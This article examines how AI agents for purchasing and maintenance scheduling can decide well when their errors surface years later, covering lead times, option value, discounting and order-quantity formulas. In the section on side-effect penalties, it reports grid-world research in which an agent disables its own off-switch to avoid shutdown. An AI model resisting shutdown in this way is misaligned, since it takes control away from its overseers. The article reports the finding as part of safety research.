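# How an AI agent should act when its errors surface only years later

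## Errors that take years to show

A late-surfacing error is a mistake that first becomes visible months or years after the decision that caused it. Many decisions in heavy industry are open to such errors, because large equipment takes a long time to build and to wear out. Companies have begun to hand some of these decisions to AI agents. It is not obvious how an agent should decide when the results are years off, or how anyone could train it or check its work in the meantime.

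An agent might, for example, buy spare parts for a group of power stations. If the parts have a lead time of three years, meaning they arrive three years after they are ordered, the agent must estimate now how many the stations will need then. A station may stand idle waiting for a part if the agent orders too few, while money is tied up in unused parts if it orders too many.

Suppose a second agent schedules overhauls for the same company's compressors and is allowed to postpone any of them. Postponing saves money this quarter, and the compressor nearly always keeps running. If the postponement was a mistake, the breakdown may come next year or in five years.

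Both cases are plausible. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives average lead times of 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for the transformers that raise a power station's output to grid voltage. PwC analysts have since put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years, according to pv magazine (2026).

Maintenance errors can stay hidden for longer. In July 2018, oil samples from a transformer at the North Hyde substation in west London showed raised moisture in a bushing, the insulated fitting that carries a high-voltage conductor through the casing. A review by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that nobody took action that matched the severity of the reading. New Energy World's report on the review adds that basic maintenance was deferred in 2022. The transformer caught fire in March 2025, six years and eight months after the oil samples,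 most likely because of that moisture, and nearly 67,000 homes and businesses lost power.

### Delay and irreversibility

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and carries it out to pursue a goal that people have set. Its policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does, such as "When stock falls below four, order six." An agent may also learn a policy that nobody has written down. A reward is a number that scores how well things went. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that scored well. A simulator is a program that imitates a warehouse or a plant, so that an agent can practise on years of simulated events in minutes.

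Feedback delay is the time between a decision and the first evidence of whether it was right. For the parts buyer, it will often exceed the lead time, since a spare can sit on its shelf for years before anyone can tell whether buying it was wise. Reversal cost is what it costs to undo a decision. People tend to run the two together, but any combination of them can occur:

- An agent orders gaskets in the wrong size from a local distributor. The fitter notices the next morning and sends them back. The evidence is fast and the reversal cheap.
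- An agent sells the last spare rotor for a discontinued pump to a scrap dealer. The pump fails that week. The evidence is fast, but no money will bring the rotor back.
- An agent keeps twelve of a common bearing where four would do. The bearing moves so slowly that the surplus takes years to notice, yet other plants will buy the extra eight at close to cost. The evidence is slow and the reversal cheap.
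- An agent orders a transformer built to the wrong rating for the load it will carry. The unit arrives three years later and fits no other site. The evidence is slow and the reversal costly.

Delay mainly hurts learning, because the agent must make its next decision before it sees how the last one turned out. Decisions that are hard to reverse can hurt even an agent with nothing left to learn, because a sensible decision can still turn out badly and leave the agent stuck with the result.

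The longer an error takes to show, the more it usually costs to reverse. Suppose that cancelling a transformer order costs 5% of the price in the first month, 40% once the manufacturer has bought the steel, and nearly all of it after delivery. If the evidence of a mistake takes three years to arrive, reversing the decision will cost nearly the full price. This is one reason it can be worth paying to decide later, with more information.

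### Why trial and error fails

Trial and error works well when the trials are quick. A program learning a board game can lose thousands of games in an afternoon, and each loss can change how it plays the next one. The parts buyer is in a different position. Say that it places 200 orders a month and that the first evidence about each order arrives with the part, after three years. Before it sees the result of its first order, it will have placed

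200 orders a month × 36 months = 7,200 orders.

With a feedback delay of one day, the same sum gives about seven.

If a flaw in the policy spoils one order in twenty, the agent will have placed 360 bad orders by the time the first part arrives. It may correct the policy the same day, but the old orders will keep arriving for another three years unless someone pays to cancel them. One bad order is also weak evidence of a flaw. If the company waits for a full year of results before it trusts the pattern, the agent will have placed 9,600 orders under the policy (200 a month for 48 months).

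A human buyer with a bad rule of thumb does this damage to one firm, but a model can run at many firms at once. Fifty firms with copies of the same agent, each ordering at the same pace, would place 360,000 orders before the first result. Copies of one model tend to err in the same direction, whereas fifty human buyers would make different mistakes, some ordering too much and others too little. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) raises a version of this worry, that organizations with similar data and similar optimization logic could all turn to the same suppliers. That would lengthen the queue for parts that already take three years.

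Fifty firms that all started together would not learn fifty times as fast as one firm, because pooling their records would give them no evidence until month 36, when they would have fifty times as much.

Even when the evidence arrives, it may be hard to interpret because so much else has happened in the meantime. Reinforcement learning researchers call the problem of working out which of many earlier actions produced a result "credit assignment". The American F-35 fighter shows how hard this can be. The share of time in which the aircraft could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% to 44% between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The GAO had earlier identified a lack of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors as problems. An analyst in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* (2026) blames years of underfunded parts and maintenance.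 That may well be right, but it would be hard to trace the fall to any one year's order for any one part, as a buyer would need to do to learn from it.

The overhaul scheduler's problem is harder still, because its early feedback is nearly always good. Suppose that postponing an overhaul either leaves a compressor's yearly chance of failure at 2% or raises it to 6%, and the agent does not know which. The agent learns almost nothing from a year without a failure, even though the accounts show that year as a success. Such a year had a 98% chance if postponing was harmless and a 94% chance if it was harmful, so an agent that began 50% confident that postponing was harmless should now be about 51% confident.

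Even with a bigger fleet, a year of failures may not show which risk is the true one. With fifty compressors, the company should expect one failure a year at the lower risk and three at the higher. But at the higher risk, it still has nearly a one-in-five chance of seeing one failure or none that year.

Sometimes records omit the evidence that would have shown an error. Such records are called censored evidence. Suppose a storeroom starts each year with four units of a part, and the plants want three, five, two and six units over four years. True demand averages four a year, but the storeroom can issue only what it has, so it records three, four, two and four, an average of 3.25. An agent that trusts those records will cut the stock to three. If the storeroom had started each year with three, the same demand would have produced a recorded average of 2.75, which seems to justify a further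 cut. The shortages show up elsewhere, as a plant's lost output or a technician's improvised repair.

When a company overhauls a machine on schedule, it cannot find out how long the machine would have run without the overhaul. A company that never postpones an overhaul therefore cannot learn from its own records whether it overhauls too often.

### Learning in wicked environments

Psychologists studied this problem in people long before it became a concern in software. Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" when feedback is accurate, plentiful and tied to the right action, and "wicked" when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. The standard example of a wicked environment is the practice of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was known for identifying typhoid before symptoms appeared. The physician felt patients' tongues, moving from one to the next with unwashed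 hands, and the predictions kept coming true because the examination spread the disease.

A purchasing agent could make a similar error. It marks a supplier as unreliable and sends it only small, occasional orders. The supplier puts those orders at the back of the queue, so they arrive late and seem to confirm the agent's opinion.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, turn the idea into a framework that compares the setting in which someone learns with the setting in which they then predict or choose. The two settings match in a kind environment, apart from random noise, and differ systematically in a wicked one. Cases may be missing from what the learner saw, the population may have changed since, or the learner's own actions may have altered the results. The storeroom records are an example of missing cases. A three-year delay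 makes a changed population more likely, because the plants whose demand the agent learned from have changed somewhat by the time it buys for them.

The distinction matters because the usual remedy for bad data is more data, which works on random noise. Hogarth and colleagues point out that larger samples might not help when the mismatch is systematic. For example, ten more years of records from a storeroom that keeps running out would make the estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

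In the "hot stove" effect, someone who has one bad experience with an option avoids it from then on, and so never finds out that the experience was unusual. The effect hides only mistaken avoidance, not mistaken trust. An agent that wrongly drops a supplier gets no further evidence about it, whereas an agent that wrongly trusts one will eventually get late parts.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) conclude that an experienced person's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had adequate opportunity to learn them. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They draw on an earlier review by James Shanteau, which found real expertise in livestock judges,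 test pilots and grain inspectors, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Good feedback was among the features that separated the two groups.

Of the two conditions, the buyer and the scheduler mainly lack the opportunity to learn. Their environment is regular enough, since transformer insulation ages and compressor bearings wear in fairly regular ways. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein discuss Philip Tetlock's study of long-term political forecasts, where experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers, and they blame the environment because history on that scale is too complex to forecast. A lack of opportunity to learn is a more hopeful diagnosis, since there may be other ways to supply it. Hogarth and colleagues report that simulation can do this for people. Participants who could watch a random process play out many times gave quite accurate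 answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong.

Kahneman and Klein found that expertise is usually "fractionated". An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable and much less good at spotting fraud. Similarly, an agent's skill at negotiating prices, where it learns the result within the hour, is no reason to trust its judgment about how many units to buy. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. When Kahneman assessed officer candidates in the Israeli army as a young man, he continued to feel sure of each verdict even after statistics from the training school had shown that the assessments were nearly worthless.

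All this research is on people, so it should be applied to AI agents with care. A language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it) has learned from textbooks on stock control, so it does not start from nothing. But textbooks do not contain a particular compressor's failure rate or next year's demand at a particular plant, and current agents do not always act on the principles they can state. The two conditions also concern what the environment makes it possible to learn, so missing records limit people and AI agents alike.

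### What agents already decide

Companies have handed some purchasing decisions to AI agents, mostly small and quick ones. Agents already negotiate terms and close deals at scale, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), while their owners are still working out how much authority to give them. Other products stop before closing a deal. EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders* (2026) describes an agent that drafts orders from supplier documents, and staff can review the drafts before an order is created.

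In April, Gartner (2026) estimated that only 5% of enterprises used agentic features in their supply chain software in 2025 and forecast that 60% would by 2030. Gartner (2026) also found that only 17% of the organizations in a survey of 140 senior supply chain leaders were pursuing an immediate redesign of their processes around AI.

Automation without AI agents is much further along, and its scale gives some idea of how much work agents could take over. The Defense Logistics Agency's *DLA Fiscal 2025 Annual Report* lists 3.9 million orders for the year, 94% of them automated, though the agency does not attribute these to AI agents. The agency also buys weapon parts with long lead times and erratic demand. For one submarine program, it bought material two years before the shipyards needed it.

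For now, the usual advice is to fully automate only low-stakes decisions. Gartner (2026) recommends this in a March release, with AI supporting human judgment on higher-stakes decisions. The advice is sensible, but much depends on how a company measures the stakes. The policy behind a $2,000 order, applied 7,200 times before the first result, is a $14.4 million decision, even though each order looks low-risk. Reviewers who check one order at a time may never notice the total.

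Maintenance teams report wide use of AI, but these reports come from people who sell it. In a survey of 2,234 maintenance and operations leaders in the United States and Canada, the maintenance software company MaintainX (2026) found that 58% of teams use AI and that 59% of those, or about a third of all teams, use or test agents. Gieger and Metzger (Metzger runs industrial AI at the software firm SAP) describe systems in energy and natural resources that dispatch crews, send out spare parts and reschedule operations on their own. Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning* (2026) reports that the airline is introducing an AI maintenance-planning platform. Deloitte's *State of AI in energy resources and industrials industry*, however, reports that companies in these industries want predictive maintenance in the near term and treat autonomous operations as a longer-term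 investment.

The MaintainX survey is weak evidence of whether these systems make good decisions. In it, 79% of teams saw unplanned downtime stay the same or increase over the past year, but the figure comes without a comparison to similar plants that did not use AI. The survey also found that 75% of respondents report a measurable return in under six months. That is long enough to count the money saved by postponing an overhaul, but usually far too short to find out whether the machine needed it.

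## Whether to commit now, wait, or pay for the right to cancel

An agent that gets its results years late can still work out, before it acts, how bad a mistake would be and whether it has to decide yet. Sometimes it should commit at once and sometimes wait for better information. Quite often a supplier will also sell it a third option, such as a place in the factory's queue that the buyer can give up for a fee.

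### Five questions before a slow decision

Before any decision whose results will take months or years to appear, the agent should answer five questions:

1. When will evidence arrive that could change the decision? The answer should name an event and a date, such as a planning ruling due in June.
2. What will it cost to reverse the decision on that date? The cost of reversing it today is the wrong figure, because reversal costs usually grow.
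3. What could the agent learn by waiting, and would it then choose differently? If it would order the part whatever the ruling, it has no reason to wait for the ruling.
4. What does waiting cost? The total should include price rises, a lost place in the queue and any stopgap equipment.
5. Does anyone offer a smaller commitment, or one that the company can cancel?

For many decisions, the agent needs only the first two answers. If the company can still reverse the decision cheaply when the evidence arrives, the agent should act.

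Developers of AI agents have begun to sort actions in a similar way, though mostly actions that take effect at once. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, put the software tools that agents use into five classes, ranging from tools that change nothing to tools whose effects nobody can take back, such as those that send information to outsiders. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a similar scheme and concludes that a better model or prompt cannot make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it. Only better tools, or a plan that leaves the irreversible steps until later, can help. When an agent buys parts, being cleverer does not make a firm order cheaper to cancel, but the agent can ask for a cancellation clause before it signs.

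Fixed classes suit software better than purchasing, because a purchase order becomes harder to reverse as it ages. *POLAR* (2026), a system that checks an agent's actions before they run, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. This is closer to what a buyer needs, but a buyer also needs to know when reversal gets harder. Labels can also be unreliable. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the originals, and nearly all the others were stricter. An agent should therefore use the reversal costs in the contract, and the dates they apply, wherever the contract gives them.

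### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of waiting by thinking about land. Arrow and Fisher published the original analysis in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Fisher gives the simplest version, with two periods, in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997).

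A landowner can develop a piece of land this year or leave it alone, and developed land stays developed. Suppose that developing now brings in $2m this year. Next year, developed land will turn out to be worth either $10m more than untouched land or $6m less, with equal chances, and the landowner will know which before having to decide again. The two choices are worth, on average:

Develop now: $2m + (½ × $10m − ½ × $6m) = $4m

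Wait: ½ × $10m + ½ × $0 = $5m

Waiting is better because the landowner then develops only if the news is good. An analyst who replaced the uncertain future with its average would miss this. On average, developed land is worth $2m more next year whether the landowner develops it now or waits, so the analyst would develop now to collect this year's $2m as well. Fisher admits to making this mistake, along with generations of other cost-benefit analysts.

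In general, let D be next year's benefit if the land is developed and U the benefit if it is untouched, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen. Then

value of waiting = E[max(D, U)] − max(E[D], E[U]).

In words, it is the average result of choosing after the news, minus the result of choosing now based on averages. Here it is $5m − $2m = $3m. It cannot be negative, since someone who has heard the news can always make the choice they would have made without it. But it leaves out the cost of the delay, here the $2m the landowner gives up this year. If developing now brought in more than $3m this year, the landowner should not wait.

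Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached the same result for business investment in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In their basic model, which Fisher retells, a firm can build a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose the factory costs $1,000, the interest rate is 10% and a widget sells for $100. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. The firm does better by waiting to see the new price, even though it loses a year of sales. If it builds now, it earns $100 this year and an average of $100 a year afterwards, which is worth $1,000 at 10%. Subtracting the cost of the factory leaves an expected profit of $100, and many firms would build on that basis. If the firm waits, it builds only when the price has risen, and then it makes $150 + $1,500 − $1,000 = $650. There is a one-half chance of that, so waiting is worth about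 $295 after discounting by one year. Fisher shows that the two models are mathematically equivalent.

Waiting and paying for the right to cancel both make sense only if the commitment is costly to reverse and information arrives before the later decision. The first condition is common in business. Pindyck (1990) observes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that firms cannot recover most of what they invest and can often delay investing.

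The second condition is easier to overlook. The overhaul scheduler would overlook it if it proposed to postpone an overhaul for a year and "see how the compressor runs". A year without a failure is such weak evidence that the agent would learn almost nothing, and it would still bear the downsides of the delay.

Sometimes information arrives only if someone acts. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that information arrives over time, whatever the landowner does. An agent that doubts a new supplier should place a small order, because it will learn nothing by placing none.

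The result is also less clear-cut when the choice is how much to commit. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions change if the landowner can develop part of the land. Economists have since debated how far the preference for waiting holds in such cases. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than most had thought, though not always. An agent choosing how many parts to order therefore cannot assume that uncertainty is a reason to order fewer.

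### A transformer the site may not need

Suppose a company is planning a plant extension that would need a $2.0m transformer. If the extension fell through, the company could resell the transformer for only $0.5m. The extension has a 50% chance of going ahead, and the company will know in a year. If it waits until then to order, the late delivery will cost it $1.2m in rented equipment and lost output. These figures exclude interest for now.

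A fair way to compare the choices is to measure how much worse the company does under each one than if it had known the answer from the start.

| Choice | Loss if the extension goes ahead | Loss if it falls through | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order now | $0 | $1.5m | $0.75m |
| Wait a year | $1.2m | $0 | $0.60m |
| Reserve a cancellable slot | $0 | $0.2m | $0.10m |

The slot in the last row is a place in the manufacturer's production queue. It keeps the original delivery date, and the company pays $0.2m only if it cancels.

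Without the slot, the company should wait, but only just. Knowing the answer before ordering would save it the whole $0.75m that ordering now loses on average, so that is the value of waiting. The delay costs $0.60m on average, which leaves a gain of $0.15m. If p is the chance that the extension goes ahead, ordering now is better than waiting once

(1 − p) × $1.5m < p × $1.2m,

which happens when p is above 1.5/2.7, or about 56%.

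That small gain disappears if there is a one-in-five chance that the answer won't come on time. Suppose the company has to order after a year even without an answer. It would then pay $1.2m for lateness half the time and lose $1.5m on an unwanted transformer the other half, an average of $1.35m. The average loss from waiting would be 0.8 × $0.60m + 0.2 × $1.35m = $0.75m, the same as from ordering now.

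The slot is much better than ordering now or waiting. It beats ordering now unless the extension is certain, and it beats waiting whenever the chance of need is above one in seven. The agent therefore doesn't need a precise forecast, and would do better to work on getting the slot than on finding out whether the chance is 50% or 60%.

A manufacturer with a full order book may not sell a slot so cheaply. According to pv magazine, demand for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, and developers are competing for limited factory slots. Still, if the chance of needing the transformer is 50%, the company could agree to a cancellation fee of up to $1.2m before waiting became the better choice.

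If no slot is on offer, the agent can try to lower the reversal cost in other ways. For example, a transformer with a standard rating that suits several sites might resell for $1.5m. Ordering it now would then lose $0.25m on average, less than half the loss from waiting.

The agent should also check that it has counted the full cost of waiting, including price rises. According to Power Magazine, transformer prices rose 77% between 2019 and 2025, or about 10% a year. Another year at that pace would add $0.2m to a late order and raise the average loss from waiting to $0.70m.

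### When doing nothing is the commitment

The rule "when in doubt, prefer the reversible option" works when the alternatives cost about the same. In the transformer case, it fails if the agent treats waiting as reversible, because a company that orders next year cannot get this year's delivery date. If the chance of need were 80%, ordering now would lose $0.30m on average and waiting would lose $0.96m, so an agent that always waited would lose an extra $0.66m on average each time it faced such a decision.

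Environmental economists met the same problem with pollution. A power company cannot recover the money it spends on filters, which is a reason to wait for better evidence of harm. But if the pollution destroys a wetland in the meantime, nobody can restore it. An agent likewise has to compare how hard it would be to undo the effects of acting now and of waiting.

Developers in a hurry for power seem to have decided that ordering too late costs more than ordering too early. The newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. It also reports that a data center takes roughly two years to build, about five months less than the average wait for a large transformer. With that average wait, a developer that ordered the transformer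 on the day construction began would have a finished building without power for about five months.

Long lead times can even reverse the usual advice to wait when uncertain. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electric utility that adds capacity to meet uncertain demand. When a plant took one year to build, more uncertainty was a reason to invest later, as in simpler models. When it took eight years, uncertainty mattered much less, and for plausible numbers it became a reason to build slightly sooner and smaller. One possible explanation is that a utility short of capacity stays short until the new plant is finished. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) uses a related model and finds that, with a long enough lag, a little uncertainty encourages investment but a lot discourages it. These are model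 results that depend on the assumed costs, but they are a good reason not to instruct an agent to delay whenever it is unsure.

Reversible actions can also do a lot of harm before anyone reverses them. Waghmare and Sufi make this point about their own classes, which they do not intend to replace judging how serious an action is. In their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what someone else had written since. Cancelling a transformer order can cause similar problems if the plant has already hired a crane and scheduled a shutdown around the delivery.

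### Penalising agents for lost options

Between 2018 and 2021, AI safety researchers tried to prevent side effects by building a preference for keeping options open into the reward. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to mention the vase in its path, and nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward whenever its actions make states of the world unreachable. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all possible states, compared with a baseline, which is usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Suppose a storeroom could end up in ten different states, four of which require a certain rotor. If the agent scraps the rotor and nobody can replace it, those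 four states become unreachable and the penalty is 0.4. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, would be the same for scrapping one rotor as for scrapping the whole storeroom.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent some extra goals, and the agent estimates how well it could pursue each one after an action and after doing nothing. Its reward becomes

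task reward − λ × (total change in its ability to pursue the extra goals ÷ a scaling factor),

where λ sets how cautious the agent is. The extra goals could be random. In one test, five of them were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner from which it could never retrieve it.

The experiments took place in grid worlds, tiny simulated rooms of a few squares, and delayed effects caused trouble even there. In one room, the agent could disable its off-switch to prevent a shutdown due a moment later. A version that compared outcomes only one step ahead found little difference between disabling the switch and doing nothing, so it disabled the switch. A version that could simulate several steps ahead left the switch alone.

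The main objection concerns the baseline, because every choice that researchers tried led to odd behaviour somewhere:

- If the baseline is the starting state, the agent tries to stop the world from changing. In one grid world it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry person could not eat it.
- If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back to be smashed.
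- If the baseline starts afresh at every step, both problems go away, but the agent can lose its reason to prevent delayed harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Wind will knock over a vase unless it closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, a broken vase is what would happen anyway, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close it.

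Their own proposal was to reward the agent for staying able to carry out possible future tasks, and to go back to a baseline that runs from the start. They left open how to choose the default behaviour.

In their framework, bad results of the default do not count as the agent's side effects. If an overhaul scheduler's default is to do nothing, it receives no penalty when a compressor fails for lack of an overhaul, even though its job is to prevent that failure. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) make the same criticism in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, using the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing means a crash. The manufacturer's overhaul schedule would be a better baseline for the compressor, but a person would have to choose and defend it, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

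Researchers also disagreed about how to set λ. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a very cautious agent and lowering λ until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues replied that the useful range may be so narrow that the designer misses it, going straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

Later work extended attainable utility preservation to more complex environments. More recent systems for language-model agents, such as POLAR, check an action just before the agent takes it. Pricing the lost option works better for the parts buyer than either approach, because the contract and the plant's records supply most of the numbers. A general penalty might still help with losses that nobody thought to price.

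### What a loss in ten years counts for today

A company that expects to lose $1m in ten years can prepare by investing a smaller sum now. At 8% a year that sum is

$1m ÷ 1.08¹⁰ ≈ $463,000.

This is the present value of the loss at a discount rate of 8%. At 3% it would be $744,000, and at 15%, $247,000.

The choice can depend entirely on the discount rate. Suppose a $600,000 overhaul today would prevent a breakdown that is otherwise certain to cost $1m in ten years. The agent should refuse the overhaul at a rate of 8% and approve it at 3%. The two options break even at about 5.2%.

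One discount rate the agent might use is the company's cost of capital, the return that its lenders and shareholders expect. This has the advantage of respecting the expectations of the people whose money it is. It also avoids the inconsistent choices that agents using different rates would make, with one refusing a repair that another would pay for. However, part of the loss may fall on people who never agreed to the company's rate, such as the customers who lost power in the North Hyde fire. Public bodies often use lower rates than companies, partly because they answer to people who will be around for longer.

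It seems reasonable to use the company's discount rate for the company's own money, and a rate set by a regulator or another public body for losses that outsiders bear. People should choose these rates openly. An agent should not take its rate from a plant manager who expects to change jobs in two years, or from the discount factor that its developers chose for training.

An agent should account for uncertainty about a future loss in the probabilities and leave the discount rate alone. Many firms raise the rate for risky projects, and an agent might do the same, but a higher rate makes a future loss look smaller. If the agent raises the rate from 8% to 15% because the breakdown is uncertain, the breakdown will look about half as serious.

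An agent that has already counted the value of waiting should not also lower its discount rate just to favour keeping options open. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) shows that, under certain conditions, an option value has the same effect as a lower discount rate on future benefits, so an agent that used both could count the same benefit twice.

Discounting is harder to justify for risks to life. If the agent discounts deaths at 8% a year, one death today counts the same as about 2.2 deaths in ten years or 47 in fifty. Many people find this indefensible. A technician who dies in ten years loses as much as one who dies tomorrow. Money is usually discounted because it can earn interest, but that reason does not apply to a life.

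The best argument on the other side is that an agent that discounts money should also discount lives. Suppose a company can save one life for every $1m it spends on safety, this year or any other. If it invests the $1m for a year at 8%, it can save 1.08 lives next year. An agent that discounts money but not lives will therefore prefer to wait. The same reasoning will apply every year, so it will never spend the money.

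This argument is sound, but it assumes that the company can delay the spending. A yearly limit on the risk to workers would prevent that, because an agent that delayed the repair would break this year's limit. People would set the limit, and the agent would discount only the money it spends to stay within it. This keeps the agent from trading a technician's safety in year ten for a saving this quarter, though whoever sets the limits for later years still has to decide what a future life is worth.

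## Ordering parts with long lead times

An agent buying a part has to decide how many to order. The basic rule dates from 1951 and requires a single division, but its inputs are harder to get right. When the lead time is years long, an agent can place dozens of orders before anyone notices that they were the wrong size.

### The critical ratio

Sometimes a manufacturer announces that it will stop making a part and gives customers one last chance to order. Each customer must guess how many it will need for as long as it keeps its equipment. Economists call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem, after a seller who buys newspapers in the morning, cannot buy more later that day and cannot sell the leftovers the next day.

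How many parts to order depends on two costs. The shortage cost is what the company loses for each unit it needs and does not have, such as the price of having a workshop copy the part. The surplus cost is the purchase price plus storage, less any scrap value, for each unit the company never uses.

Imagine the agent building up its order one unit at a time. It should add another unit as long as

chance of needing the unit × shortage cost > chance of not needing it × surplus cost.

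Each extra unit is less likely to be needed than the one before, so the two sides eventually balance. At that point, the chance that the order covers all the demand equals

critical ratio = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost).

If a shortage costs as much as a surplus, the ratio is 0.5 and the agent should order the median of its forecast. If a shortage costs nine times as much, the ratio is 0.9, and the agent should order enough to have a 90% chance of never running out.

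### A final purchase for ten years

Suppose a company must make one final purchase of a part to last ten years. Its demand over that time follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 30. Each unit short will cost $9,000 and each unit left over $1,000, so the critical ratio is 0.9. On a bell curve, 90% of outcomes lie below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order is

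100 + 1.28 × 30 ≈ 138 units.

The expected cost of this order is ($9,000 + $1,000) × 30 × 0.1755 ≈ $53,000, where 0.1755 is the height of the standard bell curve at 1.28. Ordering the average, 100 units, would raise the expected cost to about $120,000.

If the agent orders 60 units, the company will, on average, end up about 41 short and have about one left over, at an expected cost of about $373,000. The plants use only about ten units a year, so the stock should last about six years. From the seventh year, shortages will cost about $90,000 a year. But after five years, the company will have had no shortage and will have about ten units on the shelf, instead of the 88 that the better order would have left. Anyone reviewing the storeroom then would probably praise the agent for keeping less stock.

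The better order, by contrast, will probably look wasteful even at the end, because it has a 90% chance of leaving parts unused and leaves about 39 on average. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Naval Supply Systems Command Management of Inventory Items* (2026) examined Navy parts that nobody had requested for five years or more. Some parts like these are mistakes, but others are left over from sensible orders, and nobody can tell which from how long they have gone unused.

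The shortage cost is usually the least certain number in the calculation, but the best order is not very sensitive to it. Doubling the cost to $18,000 raises the best order by about ten units, and halving it lowers the order by about eleven. Discounting, which the example leaves out, lowers the order by a similar amount. If the company pays for the parts now and the shortages come ten years later, each $9,000 shortage cost is worth about $4,200 today at a discount rate of 8%, and the best order falls to about 126.

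### Why long lead times change the problem

Most purchases are not final, and the agent can order again next month. The usual rule is then to keep the stock on the shelf plus the stock on order, less anything the plants are already waiting for, at a fixed total. This total is the order-up-to level:

S = μL + zσ√L.

Here μ is the mean demand per month, σ its standard deviation and L the lead time in months. The first term covers the demand expected before a new order arrives. The second is a safety margin, and z is the number of standard deviations that matches the critical ratio. The surplus cost is now only the cost of holding a unit for another month, because the plants will probably use it later.

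With a demand of 10 a month, a standard deviation of 4, a lead time of 36 months and z = 1.28,

S = 10 × 36 + 1.28 × 4 × √36 ≈ 391.

If the company has 50 units on the shelf and 330 on order, the agent should order 11. An agent that forgot the 330 would order 341. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses L + 1 instead of L, because today's order must last until next month's order arrives. That would raise S to about 401.

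The safety margin grows only with the square root of the lead time, because months of high and low demand partly cancel out. But an error in the estimated mean adds up month after month. If the agent thinks demand is 10 parts a month and it is really 12, the agent will be 2 parts short after one month and 72 short after 36.

Suppose the agent is unsure of the mean by 20%, so that its estimate has a standard deviation of 2 a month. Over the lead time, that adds a spread of 72 units to the 24 from ordinary noise. The two combine to √(24² + 72²) ≈ 76, and

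S = 360 + 1.28 × 76 ≈ 457.

The safety margin has more than tripled, from 31 units to 97. With a lead time of one month, the same doubt about the mean would raise the margin only from 5.1 units to 5.7, so hardly anyone would bother to account for it.

Even three years of clean monthly records would leave the estimated mean uncertain by 4/√36, or about 0.67 units a month. Over a 36-month lead time, that adds up to 24 units, as much as the ordinary month-to-month variation over the same period. These figures also hold only if the next three years resemble the last three.

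An agent with the wrong estimate of mean demand can appear to perform well for a long time. Suppose demand rises to 12 parts a month and the agent keeps S at 391. Every month it orders exactly what the plants used, which seems reasonable. But demand over the lead time now averages 432, so eventually the plants are typically waiting for about 41 parts. If the agent then raises S, the extra parts arrive three years later.

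### Steps for setting the order

An agent can guard against most of this by working through five steps before it orders.

1. **Build a range of demand scenarios.** A plant might close, run harder or switch to a different pump. The agent should write down several such futures, with a demand and a probability for each, instead of adjusting one forecast up or down. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOD IG Report Calls for In-Depth Review of Military Services’ Spare Parts*, the US Army overstated its spare-parts forecasts for fiscal year 2021 by more than $200 million and also ordered $148 million of parts that it had not forecast. No single correction to the total would have fixed both errors.
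2. **Check for censored sales.** The storeroom described earlier recorded an average demand of 3.25 when the true figure was 4. That is an error of 19%, about as large as the doubt in the example above, but always in the same direction. The agent should count what the plants asked for. If it has only records of what the storeroom issued, it should treat any month that ended with an empty shelf as a minimum.
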